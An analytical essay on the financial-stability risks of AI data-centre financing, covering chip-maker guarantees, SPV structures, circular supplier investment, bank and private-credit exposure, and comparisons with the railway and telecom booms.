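Suppose an SPV still owes $5 billion when its tenant leaves, and a chip maker has guaranteed that the site and chips will be worth $4.5 billion. The site and chips sell for $3 billion. The guarantor pays $1.5 billion, the lenders lose $0.5 billion, and the SPV's owners lose everything they put in. If $1 billion of the debt is junior and $4 billion is senior, the junior lenders lose half their money and the senior lenders lose nothing.

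But the tenant may have left because demand for AI fell, which would hurt the chip maker too. The table shows what happens if the guarantor can pay only 40% of what it owes, if the assets sell for less, or both.

| | Sale price | Guarantor owes | Guarantor pays | Junior lenders lose | Senior lenders lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantor is sound | $3bn | $1.5bn | $1.5bn | $0.5bn | $0 |
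| Assets sell for less | $2bn | $2.5bn | $2.5bn | $0.5bn | $0 |
| Guarantor is in trouble | $3bn | $1.5bn | $0.6bn | $1bn | $0.4bn |
| Both | $2bn | $2.5bn | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |

A sound guarantor absorbs the whole fall in prices. When both things go wrong, the lenders lose $2 billion, four times as much as in the first case, and half of that falls on senior lenders who thought they were safe. (Some guarantees have a cap. If this one had a cap of $1.5 billion, the lenders would lose $1.5 billion in the second case even though the guarantor was sound.)

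Lenders can badly misjudge the chance that a tenant leaves while its guarantor is in trouble. Say the tenant has a 5% chance of leaving and the guarantor a 2% chance of being in trouble. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.1%. But if the guarantor is in trouble in a fifth of the cases where the tenant leaves, the chance of both is 1%. A senior lender that set its interest rate using the 0.1% figure would then be taking ten times the risk it was paid for.

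There is a reasonable case that these guarantees will rarely cost much. The borrower repays the debt gradually, so the most the guarantor could owe generally falls over time. If the tenant in the example had stayed until the SPV owed only $2 billion, a $3 billion sale would have repaid the debt in full. Supporters also argue that demand for chips will exceed supply for years, and that companies with plenty of cash should carry the risk. The case is most convincing when the debt falls faster than the chips lose value. If the debt falls more slowly, the gap between it and the chips' value can widen before it closes.

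### Meta, Anthropic and the Ohio site

Meta used residual-value guarantees for its own data centres before chip makers adopted them. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl to develop its Hyperion site in Louisiana for about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta's leases initially run for only four years, with options to extend, and Meta gave the venture a capped residual-value guarantee for the first 16 years.

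The short leases let Meta leave, but under the guarantee it may have to pay if it leaves and the site has lost value. Meta has said in its filings that such payments are "not probable" and that it has therefore recorded no liability for them.

In this arrangement Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor. Its guarantee protects lenders well if Meta is financially healthy and decides it no longer needs the building, but less well if Meta itself is short of money. However, Meta earns most of its income from advertising, so a fall in demand for AI computing would probably not stop it from paying.

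In the Anthropic deal, one group lends the money and another company has agreed to bear losses if Anthropic cannot pay. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) to raise $35 billion of debt for Anthropic's compute. Hepp estimates that all the specialist providers together have borrowed about as much against chips and other assets. The SPV, which Apollo's financing arm owns, buys chips with the money and leases them to Anthropic, so the debt stays off Anthropic's books. If the lease payments stop, the SPV can sell the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall.

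The deal's senior lenders charge an interest rate close to what Broadcom would pay, so they are treating this largely as a loan to Broadcom. The junior lenders have a claim on the chips instead. Hepp warns that the guarantee is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it, because Broadcom's credit depends on selling AI chips. He compares it to the bond insurers that backed complex debt before the 2008 crisis. The comparison fits best if several labs fail together. If Anthropic failed because it lost customers to a rival, that rival might want the chips, and Broadcom might owe little.

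At the Ohio site, Nvidia guarantees OpenAI's lease, which is worth roughly $100 billion. SB Energy, the builder, would lose money first if the site earned too little. Its lenders would rely on the rent for repayment, and Nvidia's guarantee protects that rent directly rather than a resale price.

A rent guarantee tends to pay out slowly. Suppose the lease covered 15 years of equal payments, OpenAI left after three, and Nvidia had guaranteed all the remaining rent (these terms are invented). About $80 billion of rent would remain. If a new tenant paid 60% of the old rent, Nvidia would owe $32 billion over twelve years, or about $2.7 billion a year. With no new tenant, it would owe about $6.7 billion a year. Nvidia had over $80 billion of revenue in a recent quarter and could comfortably afford either amount, so the danger comes from many such guarantees falling due at the same time.

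Nvidia may give many more guarantees. In August it announced a $500 billion financing partnership with Wall Street firms, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said the company might support the residual value of up to 25% of an opportunity, case by case. If it did so for the full $500 billion, the guarantees would come to $125 billion. The Business Times expects potentially tens of billions of dollars in new guarantees, on top of roughly $70 billion of backstops that AI companies had already given.

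Suppliers can also guarantee demand. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, through early 2032. This guarantee starts to cost money earlier than a residual-value guarantee would, because Nvidia has to pay for unsold capacity even if CoreWeave never defaults.

### When a supplier pays its own customer

In circular financing, a supplier funds or guarantees a customer that then buys from it. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and owns $10 billion of the lab's shares, but its cash has fallen by only $3 billion. If the lab thrives, the chip maker will have bought its stake cheaply. If the lab fails, the shares will be worthless, and the sales will never have reflected outside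 demand.

*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such ties are, using data on investments and supply relationships for 1,246 AI firms. It found 972 investment relationships between AI firms from 2021 to 2025. Deals that included an AI firm as an investor made up 55.2% of the investment other AI firms received. The paper counts a deal as circular if the investor and the firm receiving the money also traded with each other at any point in those five years. Circular deals made up 16.1% of deals between AI firms but 46.4% of their value, so they were larger on average than the other deals. In 64% of the circular relationships, the investor was the supplier.

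The 46.4% figure probably overstates how much of the funding is circular. If a supplier puts $1 billion into a $10 billion funding round, all $10 billion counts as circular, because the data do not show how much each investor paid. The definition also includes firms that traded years before or after the investment, even if no agreement linked the trade to the investment.

Much of this is ordinary business. A tractor maker that lets a farmer pay after the harvest is financing its own customer, and the arrangement is sound as long as the harvest brings in enough to cover the price. Frost and colleagues point out that suppliers can be better lenders than banks, because they see how heavily a customer uses their products and how quickly its business is growing. A cloud company likewise knows a good deal about a lab that runs on its servers.

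When suppliers invest in their customers, the risk depends mainly on whether those customers can eventually pay with money from their own customers. Large cloud companies and chip makers hold over $100 billion of equity in model developers and cloud start-ups, according to a November speech by Fed Governor Michael Barr, reported in EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). That is small next to the suppliers' balance sheets, but the start-ups depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI together now have revenue of about $27 billion a quarter. At that rate, their customers would pay them more in a year than suppliers have invested in the whole group so far. This makes the equity stakes look more like supplier credit than they would have two years ago, though both labs still spend more than they earn.

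The debt may be more worrying than the shares. The Culled Criterion's *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026) cites IMF figures linking $650 billion of debt, through circular deals, to $1.4 trillion of future cloud and chip revenue. A supplier whose customer fails can write off its shares in that customer and carry on, but it still has to repay the money it borrowed to build for them. Circular deals also obscure how much demand there really is, which makes it harder for lenders to judge the risk, a problem the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) raises.

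### Two totals of about $3 trillion

The Fed and Moody's have each added up what large technology companies have promised to pay but don't record as debt. The Fed's figures run to mid-2026. Moody's published its own in September, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026).

| | Federal Reserve | Moody's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and Broadcom | The same list without Nvidia and Broadcom |
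| Leases that have not begun | Over $1tn | Over $1tn |
| Purchase commitments | Over $2tn, including guarantees | $1.57tn |
| Guarantees | Included above | $137bn |
| Total | Over $3tn | About $2.8tn |

The Fed's and Moody's lease figures are close, which makes sense because hyperscalers sign most of the big leases. (S&P Global Ratings' lower figure of $675 billion, which Hepp cites, may be older, since it is close to the $662 billion Moody's gives for last year.) Excluding leases, the Fed's total is at least $300 billion higher than Moody's. Nvidia and Broadcom probably account for most of the difference, since both guarantee customers' debts and chip companies often commit to buying components well in advance. The categories may also differ slightly. The Fed counts take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it takes the goods, and Barr said its total includes energy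 contracts.

Guarantees make up about 5% of the $2.8 trillion that Moody's counted, though they rose from $51 billion to $137 billion in a year. Purchase commitments grew even faster, from $528 billion to $1.57 trillion. So most of the total is promises that companies expect to keep in the normal course of business.

For that reason, adding $3 trillion to the seven companies' recorded debt of roughly $800 billion would overstate what they owe. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) notes that the figures are undiscounted, so a dollar due in fifteen years counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow. At a 6% interest rate, $1 trillion of rent due in equal payments over 15 years would be worth only about $650 billion today. The companies will also get buildings, electricity and chips in return for most of the money, and a guarantor pays only what is still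 owed after a sale.

In another way, the totals are too low because they leave out the labs' commitments, including roughly $900 billion from Anthropic. But adding those commitments to the totals would count some of the same money more than once. For example, Anthropic promises to pay a cloud company, which has promised rent to a developer, which has promised to repay a fund. The same money can settle all three debts, but if Anthropic doesn't pay, the cloud company still owes the rent and has to find the money elsewhere.

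## How exposed are banks, insurers and private lenders?

Many of the developers and funds in these chains owe money to banks. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Federal Reserve estimated that the parent companies of the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the AI buildout. Those banks could probably absorb heavy losses on that exposure. It is harder to tell how insurers and private credit funds would fare, because they hold much of the riskier debt and supervisors know less about where they have lent.

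### What the $1 trillion includes

The $1 trillion figure covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, SPVs related to advanced computing, private credit vehicles and utility companies, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026). Some of these borrowers are much safer than others. If AI disappointed, Microsoft could repay its loans from its other businesses, and a utility could still sell power to households and factories. A developer whose only tenant is losing money has no similar source of income. Because the figure combines all these borrowers, it is a poor guide to how much banks would lose.

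The Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more detail, though its data end in late 2025. It adds up business loans to software, energy and semiconductor companies from banks with at least $100 billion of assets. The banks had promised these companies about $450 billion, of which the companies had borrowed about $150 billion. On average, the amount promised equalled 25% of a bank's tier 1 capital and the amount borrowed equalled 9%. (Tier 1 capital is a bank's core capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first.)

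Both amounts matter, because companies in trouble tend to draw on their credit lines before they stop paying. Suppose 30% of these borrowers defaulted and the banks lost half of what they had lent them. The loss would be $22.5 billion on the amount borrowed in late 2025, but $67.5 billion if the borrowers had first used their full credit lines.

The $450 billion figure includes loans to every company in those industries, so a loan to a utility counts even if the utility supplies no data centres. It leaves out loans secured on buildings and loans to funds that lend to AI companies. The Fed's $1 trillion figure includes developers, SPVs and private credit vehicles, which probably explains much of the difference. Bank exposure therefore hasn't necessarily doubled since late 2025.

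The Bank of England estimates hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including their debt and off-balance-sheet commitments, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). This is not an estimate of what banks have lent. It is close to the total debt and other obligations that the Fed counted at seven technology companies.

### Lending to a fund that lends to a data centre

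A bank can be exposed to a data centre without lending to it, by lending to a fund that does. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million. The developer puts in $20 million, a bank lends $50 million, and a private credit fund makes a junior loan of $30 million. The fund got $18 million of that from its investors and borrowed $12 million from the same bank. If the developer defaults, the bank has first claim on the proceeds from selling the site, and the fund has second. The fund has no other assets, and it must repay the bank's $12 million before its investors get anything.

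| Sale price | Developer loses | Fund's investors lose | Bank loses on its direct loan | Bank loses on its loan to the fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80m | $20m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $60m | $20m | $18m | $0 | $2m |
| $45m | $20m | $18m | $5m | $12m |

At $60 million the bank loses almost nothing, because the developer and the fund's investors take most of the loss. At $45 million it loses $17 million, more than three times what it would expect if it looked only at its direct loan. A real fund usually holds many loans and could repay the bank from the others, but that helps much less if most of those also went to data centres.

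In the bank's records, the second loan may appear only as credit to a financial company. Banks had promised over $2.8 trillion of credit to other financial institutions by the second quarter of 2026, International Business Times reported. That total covers lending for every purpose, and the share that reaches data centres is unknown. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has acknowledged that it is hard to track where the money ends up. At the Fed's October meeting, several policymakers worried that supervisors' data might not fully capture banks' indirect exposure, including credit lines to private credit funds.

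US private credit vehicles held about $1.9 trillion of assets at the end of 2025, up from roughly $240 billion in 2012, according to EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026). If Hepp's estimate of $200 billion of private credit for AI is right, AI borrowers account for very roughly a tenth of those assets. A typical fund could survive losses on a tenth of its loans, but a fund that specialises in data centres has more of its loans at risk and might not survive.

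### A $38 billion loan that was hard to sell

Banks often make a large construction loan intending to sell most of it to other lenders. They earn a fee for arranging the loan and get their money back to lend again. Until they find buyers, though, they carry the whole risk.

JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG have spent more than six months trying to sell $38 billion of construction debt for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle is leasing. The Financial Times reported this, and *This is getting ugly* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, repeats it. Some of the lenders have reportedly considered selling at a discount. The debt is more than twice the $14.9 billion that the data provider MSCI estimated banks had lent for data centres in the year to September 2025, so even year-old figures can be badly out of date.

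Banks also struggled to sell a separate $18 billion loan for an Oracle-linked site in New Mexico, quoting it at 89–91 cents on the dollar. If the lenders sold the $38 billion at 90 cents, they would lose $3.8 billion even if the borrower never missed a payment. Such a price may mean that many investors already own as much Oracle-linked debt as they want, rather than that they expect a default.

The banks have also explored passing the riskiest part of the $38 billion to private credit funds and other investors. In one common arrangement, the bank keeps the loan and pays investors to cover the first losses, much like buying insurance. Suppose the investors agreed to cover the first 10%, or $3.8 billion. The banks would then bear only the losses above that amount, which would be $2.2 billion if the loans lost $6 billion.

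Investors usually put up the money in advance, so the bank isn't exposed to the risk that they can't pay later. But they may have borrowed some of it. If they borrowed half of the $3.8 billion from other banks, those banks would have $1.9 billion at risk from losses that the banking system had supposedly passed on. The transfer reduces risk more when investors use their own money and can wait years for a return, as many pension funds can.

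### What defaults would cost the banks

The Chicago Fed's averages imply that the large banks have very roughly $1.7 trillion of tier 1 capital between them. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks lost a combined $550 billion or so in a hypothetical severe recession, and all stayed above their minimum capital requirements.

| Share of the $1tn that defaults | Share of defaulted loans lost | Banks lose | As a share of tier 1 capital | As a share of 2025 stress-test losses |
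| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 40% | $40bn | 2% | 7% |
| 30% | 50% | $150bn | 9% | 27% |
| 60% | 60% | $360bn | 21% | 65% |

These percentages are approximate because the figures cover different groups of banks. They also exclude the profits that banks would earn on their other business in the meantime. The $150 billion loss still looks more like a very bad year than a banking crisis. To lose as much as in the stress test, banks would have to lose more than half of their entire $1 trillion exposure, including their loans to Microsoft and the utilities.

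A 30% default rate would be extreme, because it would require defaults by many companies that currently look sound. In the Chicago Fed's data, about $65 billion of the commitments, or around 14% of the total, went to companies rated B or lower, which means they are highly speculative. If all of these companies used their full credit lines and defaulted, and banks lost half the money, the loss would be about $33 billion.

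The Chicago Fed describes how that might happen. Many lower-rated software companies are unprofitable and rely on new money from investors. If that money stopped, they would cut their infrastructure spending, and chip makers, energy companies and data centres could be left with capacity they couldn't sell. Much more efficient AI models could have a similar effect if they reduced demand for chips and power. Either way, loans to several industries would go bad together. Commitments to energy and semiconductor companies alone exceed 20% of tier 1 capital at about a third of the large banks.

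Losses would also fall unevenly. In a hypothetical system of ten equal banks, each with $170 billion of capital, the combined loss might be $150 billion. If two of the banks had made half of the loans, each would lose $37.5 billion, or 22% of its capital, while the other eight would each lose less than 6%. Those two could have to cut their lending or raise money from frightened shareholders even while the system as a whole looked healthy.

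An AI crash could also coincide with a recession. Only some of its losses would then add to those in the stress test, because the test already includes defaults on business loans.

### Whether the danger lies outside the banks

There is a good case that the banks are sound. The Fed's November report found their regulatory capital close to record highs, although they still had large paper losses on fixed-rate assets. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, said in August that he was "not as worried" about leverage because the borrowers were companies with high earnings, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). His argument is somewhat weaker now that three of the hyperscalers have reported negative free cash flow for the third quarter. Torsten Slok pointed out in August that the data-centre buildout was less than half the size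 of the US housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP.

The housing crash did so much damage partly because of its size and partly because banks and funds had paid for mortgage securities with very short-term loans. When lenders refused to renew those loans, the borrowers had to sell at almost any price. Bowman sees less danger of that now. She said in November that banks, life insurers, pension funds, mutual funds and private credit firms all have some exposure to AI financing, but most are well capitalised and have stable funding (from EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026)). However, she also said the links between companies make it difficult to judge whether each one can meet its obligations.

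Life insurers and hedge funds have less room to absorb losses than banks. The Fed found that leverage at the largest life insurers was historically high, and that hedge fund leverage was the highest since the data began in 2013. A hypothetical insurer with $100 of assets and $8 of capital that held $4 of junior AI debt would lose a quarter of its capital if that debt lost half its value. But much of what life insurers owe isn't due for many years, so they can often wait for prices to recover when a hedge fund would have to sell.

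A private credit fund that has borrowed little passes most of its losses to its investors. This protects banks, but the investors may all want their money back at once. The Fed's report noted that the share prices of business development companies had fallen, and that funds were limiting withdrawals while more money flowed out than in. These limits prevent a rush to sell loans cheaply, but they may also prompt investors in other funds to withdraw before those funds impose limits too. Fed Governor Michael Barr has warned that opaque financing can make sell-offs worse because investors can't tell where the risk is.

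Lichtenberg reported that 87% of 23 market professionals surveyed in September and October named AI as a leading risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. The sample is tiny, and respondents were also thinking of high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks, so the survey is only weak evidence about lending.

Technology companies would absorb some of the losses before lenders did. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) examined the filings of the seven companies in the Fed's figures and found guarantees for other companies capped at about $115 billion in total in mid-2026. Nvidia's August guarantee for the Ohio site, capped at $105 billion, raised the total to about $220 billion. That is more than the $150 billion loss in the table, but nearly half of it comes from that single Nvidia guarantee. The guarantees also cover particular projects, and many of the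 banks' loans have no such protection.

On balance, direct bank lending looks manageable. A banking problem seems more likely to begin with funds or SPVs that fail together, draw on their credit lines and leave banks with losses on lending they hadn't connected to AI. The evidence for this is mostly about how the financing works, because the data don't capture the size of banks' links to these funds and SPVs.

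### Disclosure, stress tests and limits

Better reporting would probably be the cheapest remedy. For each large loan to an SPV or fund, a bank could tell its supervisor who the final tenants and guarantors are. Supervisors could then add up all the lending that depends on OpenAI's rent or Broadcom's guarantee, regardless of which company formally borrowed the money. Funds would have to report too, because a bank may not know everything a fund owns.

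This might lead lenders who could see the connections to charge more for loans that involve them, though it wouldn't stop anyone from making a bad loan. It could also calm a sell-off if it showed that most institutions had little exposure.

The annual stress test already covers the large banks' AI exposures, as EconoTimes notes, but a test based on a general recession could miss losses that come from a shared tenant. A more useful scenario would have a large AI lab and its guarantor fail together while private credit funds draw on their credit lines. Fed Chair Kevin Warsh said in November that staff had begun modelling AI scenarios, from a growth boom to a disappointment. Those models would have to include insurers and funds to capture the losses that matter most.

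The Fed has also proposed disclosing more about the models and scenarios in its stress tests, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Reports on Banking Sector Developments*. Outsiders could then check the models for mistakes, but banks that know the test in advance could favour loans that do well in it, even if those loans are unsafe. In April the Fed separately loosened a limit on banks' total leverage to make it easier for them to hold safe assets such as government bonds. The change was unrelated to AI, but it relaxes one of the rules that keep capital in the banks.

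US rules generally stop the largest banks from having more than 25% of their tier 1 capital at stake with any one borrower. A bank must also check whether borrowers depend on each other financially, but only once its exposure to one of them passes 5% of its capital. Suppose a bank with $200 billion of capital lends $5 billion to each of ten developers, all with the same tenant. Each loan is only 2.5% of its capital, so the bank wouldn't have to count them together, even though $50 billion depends on one company's rent. Supervisors could close this gap by also counting loans by tenant and guarantor. This would do little to protect the financial system, though, if lending above the limit moved to funds that borrow from the same banks.

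A more drastic proposal, from AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*, is to stop pension funds from buying or keeping speculative securities linked to data centres, possibly by forcing them to divest. Pensioners are poorly placed to judge these deals, so the aim is reasonable. But if many pension funds had to sell at once, prices could fall sharply and cause some of the losses the policy is meant to prevent. Banning only new purchases would avoid that, but borrowers would have to find other lenders, and some would probably turn to life insurers, whose leverage is already high.

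## How did earlier infrastructure booms end?

Investors overbuilt new infrastructure in all three of the booms below and lost much of their money, but only the US railroad boom ended in a banking panic that began with the builders' own debts.

| | British railways, 1840s | US railroads, 1865–1873 | Telecoms, 1996–2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment compared with GDP | 7.3% in the peak year, 1847 | Perhaps 4% in an average year | About 1% of one year's GDP in total, for US long-distance fibre |
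| Who paid | Individuals, mostly through shares | Bondholders and banks | Shareholders and bondholders |
| What started the fall | Higher interest rates, a poor harvest and calls for more money | Investors sold railroad bonds | Traffic grew far more slowly than companies had forecast |
| Investors' losses | Railway shares fell 64% | Many railroads failed or defaulted | Technology shares fell by over three-quarters, and WorldCom went bankrupt |
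| Banks | Several failed in 1847, after a crash in grain prices | Panic spread through several states | No general crisis |
| What remained | About 60% of the approved track | A rail network that kept growing | Fibre that filled up years later |

The 4% figure is very rough. Far Outliers (2022), a blog, puts total US railroad investment at $3.7 billion by 1873, three times the level at the end of the Civil War. The increase averaged about $300 million a year, in an economy that produced something like $8 billion a year. By comparison, the five hyperscalers' capex this year is about 2.4% of US GDP.

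### Railway shares on instalments

British railway companies needed Parliament's approval because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 91 miles of new track in 1843 and 4,538 miles in 1846. The network was about 2,000 miles long when the boom began.

Promoters could launch so many lines at once because investors didn't have to pay the full cost of their shares upfront. A buyer typically put down less than 10% and promised to pay the rest when the company called for it. Suppose a £50 share required a deposit of £5. If its price rose by £5, the buyer doubled their money, even though the gain was only 10% of the full cost. But the buyer still owed £45, and if they didn't pay, the company could take the share back or sue them.

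Campbell (2011), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, collected daily prices for every railway security on the London Stock Exchange from 1843 to 1850. People who bought new issues in 1845 made an average of 107% on the first day of trading, but would have made about 7% if they had paid the full cost up front. By the end of that year, the exchange listed 186 new railway companies, whose shareholders had paid £15.6 million and still owed £142 million, more than a quarter of Britain's GDP. The money already paid in could have fully financed only about 18 of the companies.

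Railway companies then made calls, which required shareholders to pay further instalments on their shares. Campbell examined 971 calls and found that a share fell by an average of 9.7% relative to other railway shares in the week of a call. About half of that drop was temporary, probably because people were selling shares to raise the cash they owed.

AI builders have also promised large future payments in leases and purchase contracts. The Fed's total of about $3 trillion is roughly 9% of US GDP, which is smaller relative to the economy than the railway calls were. It is also owed mainly by companies with large incomes, while many railway shareholders were middle-class families.

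*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) dates the peak in railway shares to July 1845 and their lowest point to October 1849. It reports that railway investment kept rising for two years after the peak, from £13.1 million in 1845 to £43.9 million in 1847. Campbell cites another estimate that puts the 1847 figure at 6.7% of GDP. Companies kept building because they already had approvals and their shareholders' promises of money, and a half-built line earned nothing. Growing capex today is therefore weak evidence that investors will eventually get their money back.

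Shareholders did badly for several reasons at once. Odlyzko found that lines cost about 50% more than planned and brought in 30–40% less revenue, and that running costs took half of that revenue instead of the expected 40%. The official forecasts were for profits of about 7% of capital, which for a line meant to cost £100 implies revenue of £11.70 and a profit of £7. With revenue 35% lower, the line would bring in £7.60 and have £3.80 left after running costs. That is a return of 2.5% on the actual cost of £150, while British government bonds paid about 3%.

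Demand grew, but the network grew faster. Total railway revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, while the track in service grew by a factor of 2.7. Revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848 and didn't return to its 1845 level until 1856.

Economists disagree about whether investors should have seen this coming. Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 they had enough information to know that railways as a whole couldn't pay what they hoped. Campbell argues that the new shares weren't especially expensive. To match the yield on other companies' shares, a new railway had to pay at least 5.3% a year on its capital, and established lines were paying up to 7.2%. Both could be right, because a price can be reasonable given a forecast that turns out to be badly wrong. Campbell and Turner's *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* also found that very few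 investors were naive, and that railway insiders did no better than other experienced investors. So it isn't very reassuring that the people who know AI best are investing their own money in it.

Ordinary shareholders took most of the losses. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares that had originally cost £50 and once reached £120, but were worth £20 by late 1849. People who held railway bonds or preference shares, which had first claim on profits, almost always did well.

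Britain also had a severe banking crisis in October 1847, but railways were only part of the cause. Harvests had failed in 1846, and paying for imported food drained gold from the Bank of England, which raised interest rates. When grain prices then fell, more than fifty grain merchants collapsed, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. Several banks failed within a week. The panic eased after the government let the Bank issue notes without gold behind them. The fall in railway shares probably worsened the panic, because it had already bankrupted many businesses and made people doubt the financial system.

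The railways themselves survived, and the network eventually grew to about four times its 1849 length. Many people think the mania was therefore worth it, but Odlyzko and the historians William Quinn and John Turner were less sure when Harford (2025) put this view to them in *Are bubbles good, actually?* The network had a reputation for inefficiency, though Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planners in the 1840s would probably have built an even worse one.

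### A bank with too many railroad bonds

US railroads relied much more on bonds, so their financial trouble spread to banks more directly. Jay Cooke's bank had become known for selling government bonds during the Civil War. By 1869 it was also financing the Northern Pacific, a planned railway from Duluth, on Lake Superior, to Seattle. The historian Richard White told Smithsonian Magazine that the railway was probably Cooke's riskiest investment. Railroad owners often earned more from construction, land and mineral rights than from running trains, so they could profit from building a line even if it was unlikely to carry much traffic.

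By 1873 there were so many railroads that freight rates had started to fall. Investors sold railroad bonds, and railroads that needed new loans to repay old ones couldn't get them. Some defaulted on their bank debts. Jay Cooke's bank went bankrupt on September 18. Two days later the New York Stock Exchange closed for the first time in its history and stayed shut for ten days, according to Federal Reserve History's *Banking Panics of the Gilded Age*. Other banks failed, and the country entered its longest recorded depression (Liberty Street Economics, 2016).

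A British shareholder who lost money on a railway usually owed nothing to anyone, apart from unpaid calls on the shares. Cooke's bank owed money to depositors, who could demand it at any time. Once it stopped paying, people with money in other banks had a reason to withdraw it too.

The depression had other causes besides railroads. A financial crisis had already begun in Vienna, and huge fires in Chicago and Boston had strained US finances. Historians still argue about how much each mattered.

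### Fibre that waited for traffic

In the late 1990s, telecom companies spent around $100 billion, by Odlyzko's rough estimate, laying long-distance fibre-optic cable across the United States. Executives at WorldCom's internet division claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean almost 2,000-fold growth in three years. Traffic was actually closer to doubling every year, which would mean eightfold growth over the same period. Engineers also learned to send much more data through each strand of fibre, so companies needed even less new cable.

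When the expected revenue didn't arrive, companies that had borrowed to build couldn't repay their debts. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 owing tens of billions of dollars. But the US recession of 2001 was short and mild, and the banking system survived it. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing telecoms with AI, points out that the optimists were eventually right about demand. By then, bankruptcies had wiped out many of the original investors.

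AI firms could make a similar mistake even if AI use keeps growing, because models' efficiency may grow faster.

### Did these booms cause recessions?

The BIS's June 2026 annual report compared AI with four earlier booms: canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. In each case, it argued, a real breakthrough attracted more money than commercial returns could justify. Investment then fell, "inducing economy-wide recessions".

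The 1840s fit this only loosely. Odlyzko's data list 1848 as a depression year, and nominal GDP fell by 4%. But consumer prices fell by 18%, so Britain's output may have grown. Railway investment fell by £10.8 million that year, less than half of the £24 million fall in GDP, and failed harvests had done a lot of harm on their own. The larger cut in railway spending came in 1849 and 1850, when business was already recovering.

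A mild recession followed the dotcom boom. The panic of 1873 would better support the BIS's argument, but the BIS doesn't list it. For the 1830s, the BIS points to canals, while Liberty Street Economics blames railroads for the panic of 1837, which suggests that it is hard to attribute a recession to one industry. The Great Depression had many causes besides electrification.

Economies often went into recession after these booms, and falling investment probably contributed. But the record doesn't show that overbuilding alone was enough to cause a recession.

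The BIS also charted how fast investment grew in each boom. Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) took this to mean that AI had "dwarfed past bubbles", but the chart shows growth from a low point, not the size of each boom. For AI, the chart includes only the hyperscalers' capital spending, which has grown about fivefold since 2023. For the railway mania, it includes all investment in Britain, which roughly tripled between 1843 and 1847. Railway investment alone grew ninefold in those four years, so the railway boom was faster. It was also about three times as large relative to the economy.

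### What debt adds

In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Jordà, Schularick and Taylor studied 140 recessions in 17 rich countries between 1870 and 2013. They defined a bubble as a rise in share or house prices well above trend, followed by a fall of about 15% or more. They checked whether bank lending had grown faster than usual before each recession, and tracked GDP per person for five years.

After a recession with no bubble, GDP per person was typically about 7% above its previous peak by the fifth year. The table shows how many percentage points lower this gain was after each kind of bubble.

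| Before the recession | 1870–2013 | 1948–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share bubble, slow growth in lending | 2.4 (unclear) | 0.8 (unclear) |
| Share bubble, fast growth in lending | 3.7 | 1.5 (unclear) |
| Housing bubble, slow growth in lending | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Housing bubble, fast growth in lending | 8.5 | 7.5 |

("Unclear" means that the effect could easily be zero.)

Housing bubbles accompanied by rapid growth in lending were by far the worst. Debt seems to have made share bubbles worse too, but the evidence is weak. The gap between the two estimates, 2.4 and 3.7, is smaller than the uncertainty in either, and since 1948 share bubbles have had no clear effect, with or without rapid growth in lending. Share bubbles have also rarely led to banking trouble in the same data. Since 1948, 7 of the 37 recessions that followed a share bubble alone came with a financial crisis, compared with 11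 of the 18 that followed bubbles in both shares and housing.

This is mildly reassuring about AI, since an AI crash would look more like a share bubble bursting than a housing bubble bursting. But the study counts only lending by banks and similar institutions, not the bonds and private credit that supply much of the money for data centres, so heavy AI borrowing might barely show up in its measure. It also tracks prices rather than construction, and a fall in construction causes additional economic harm.

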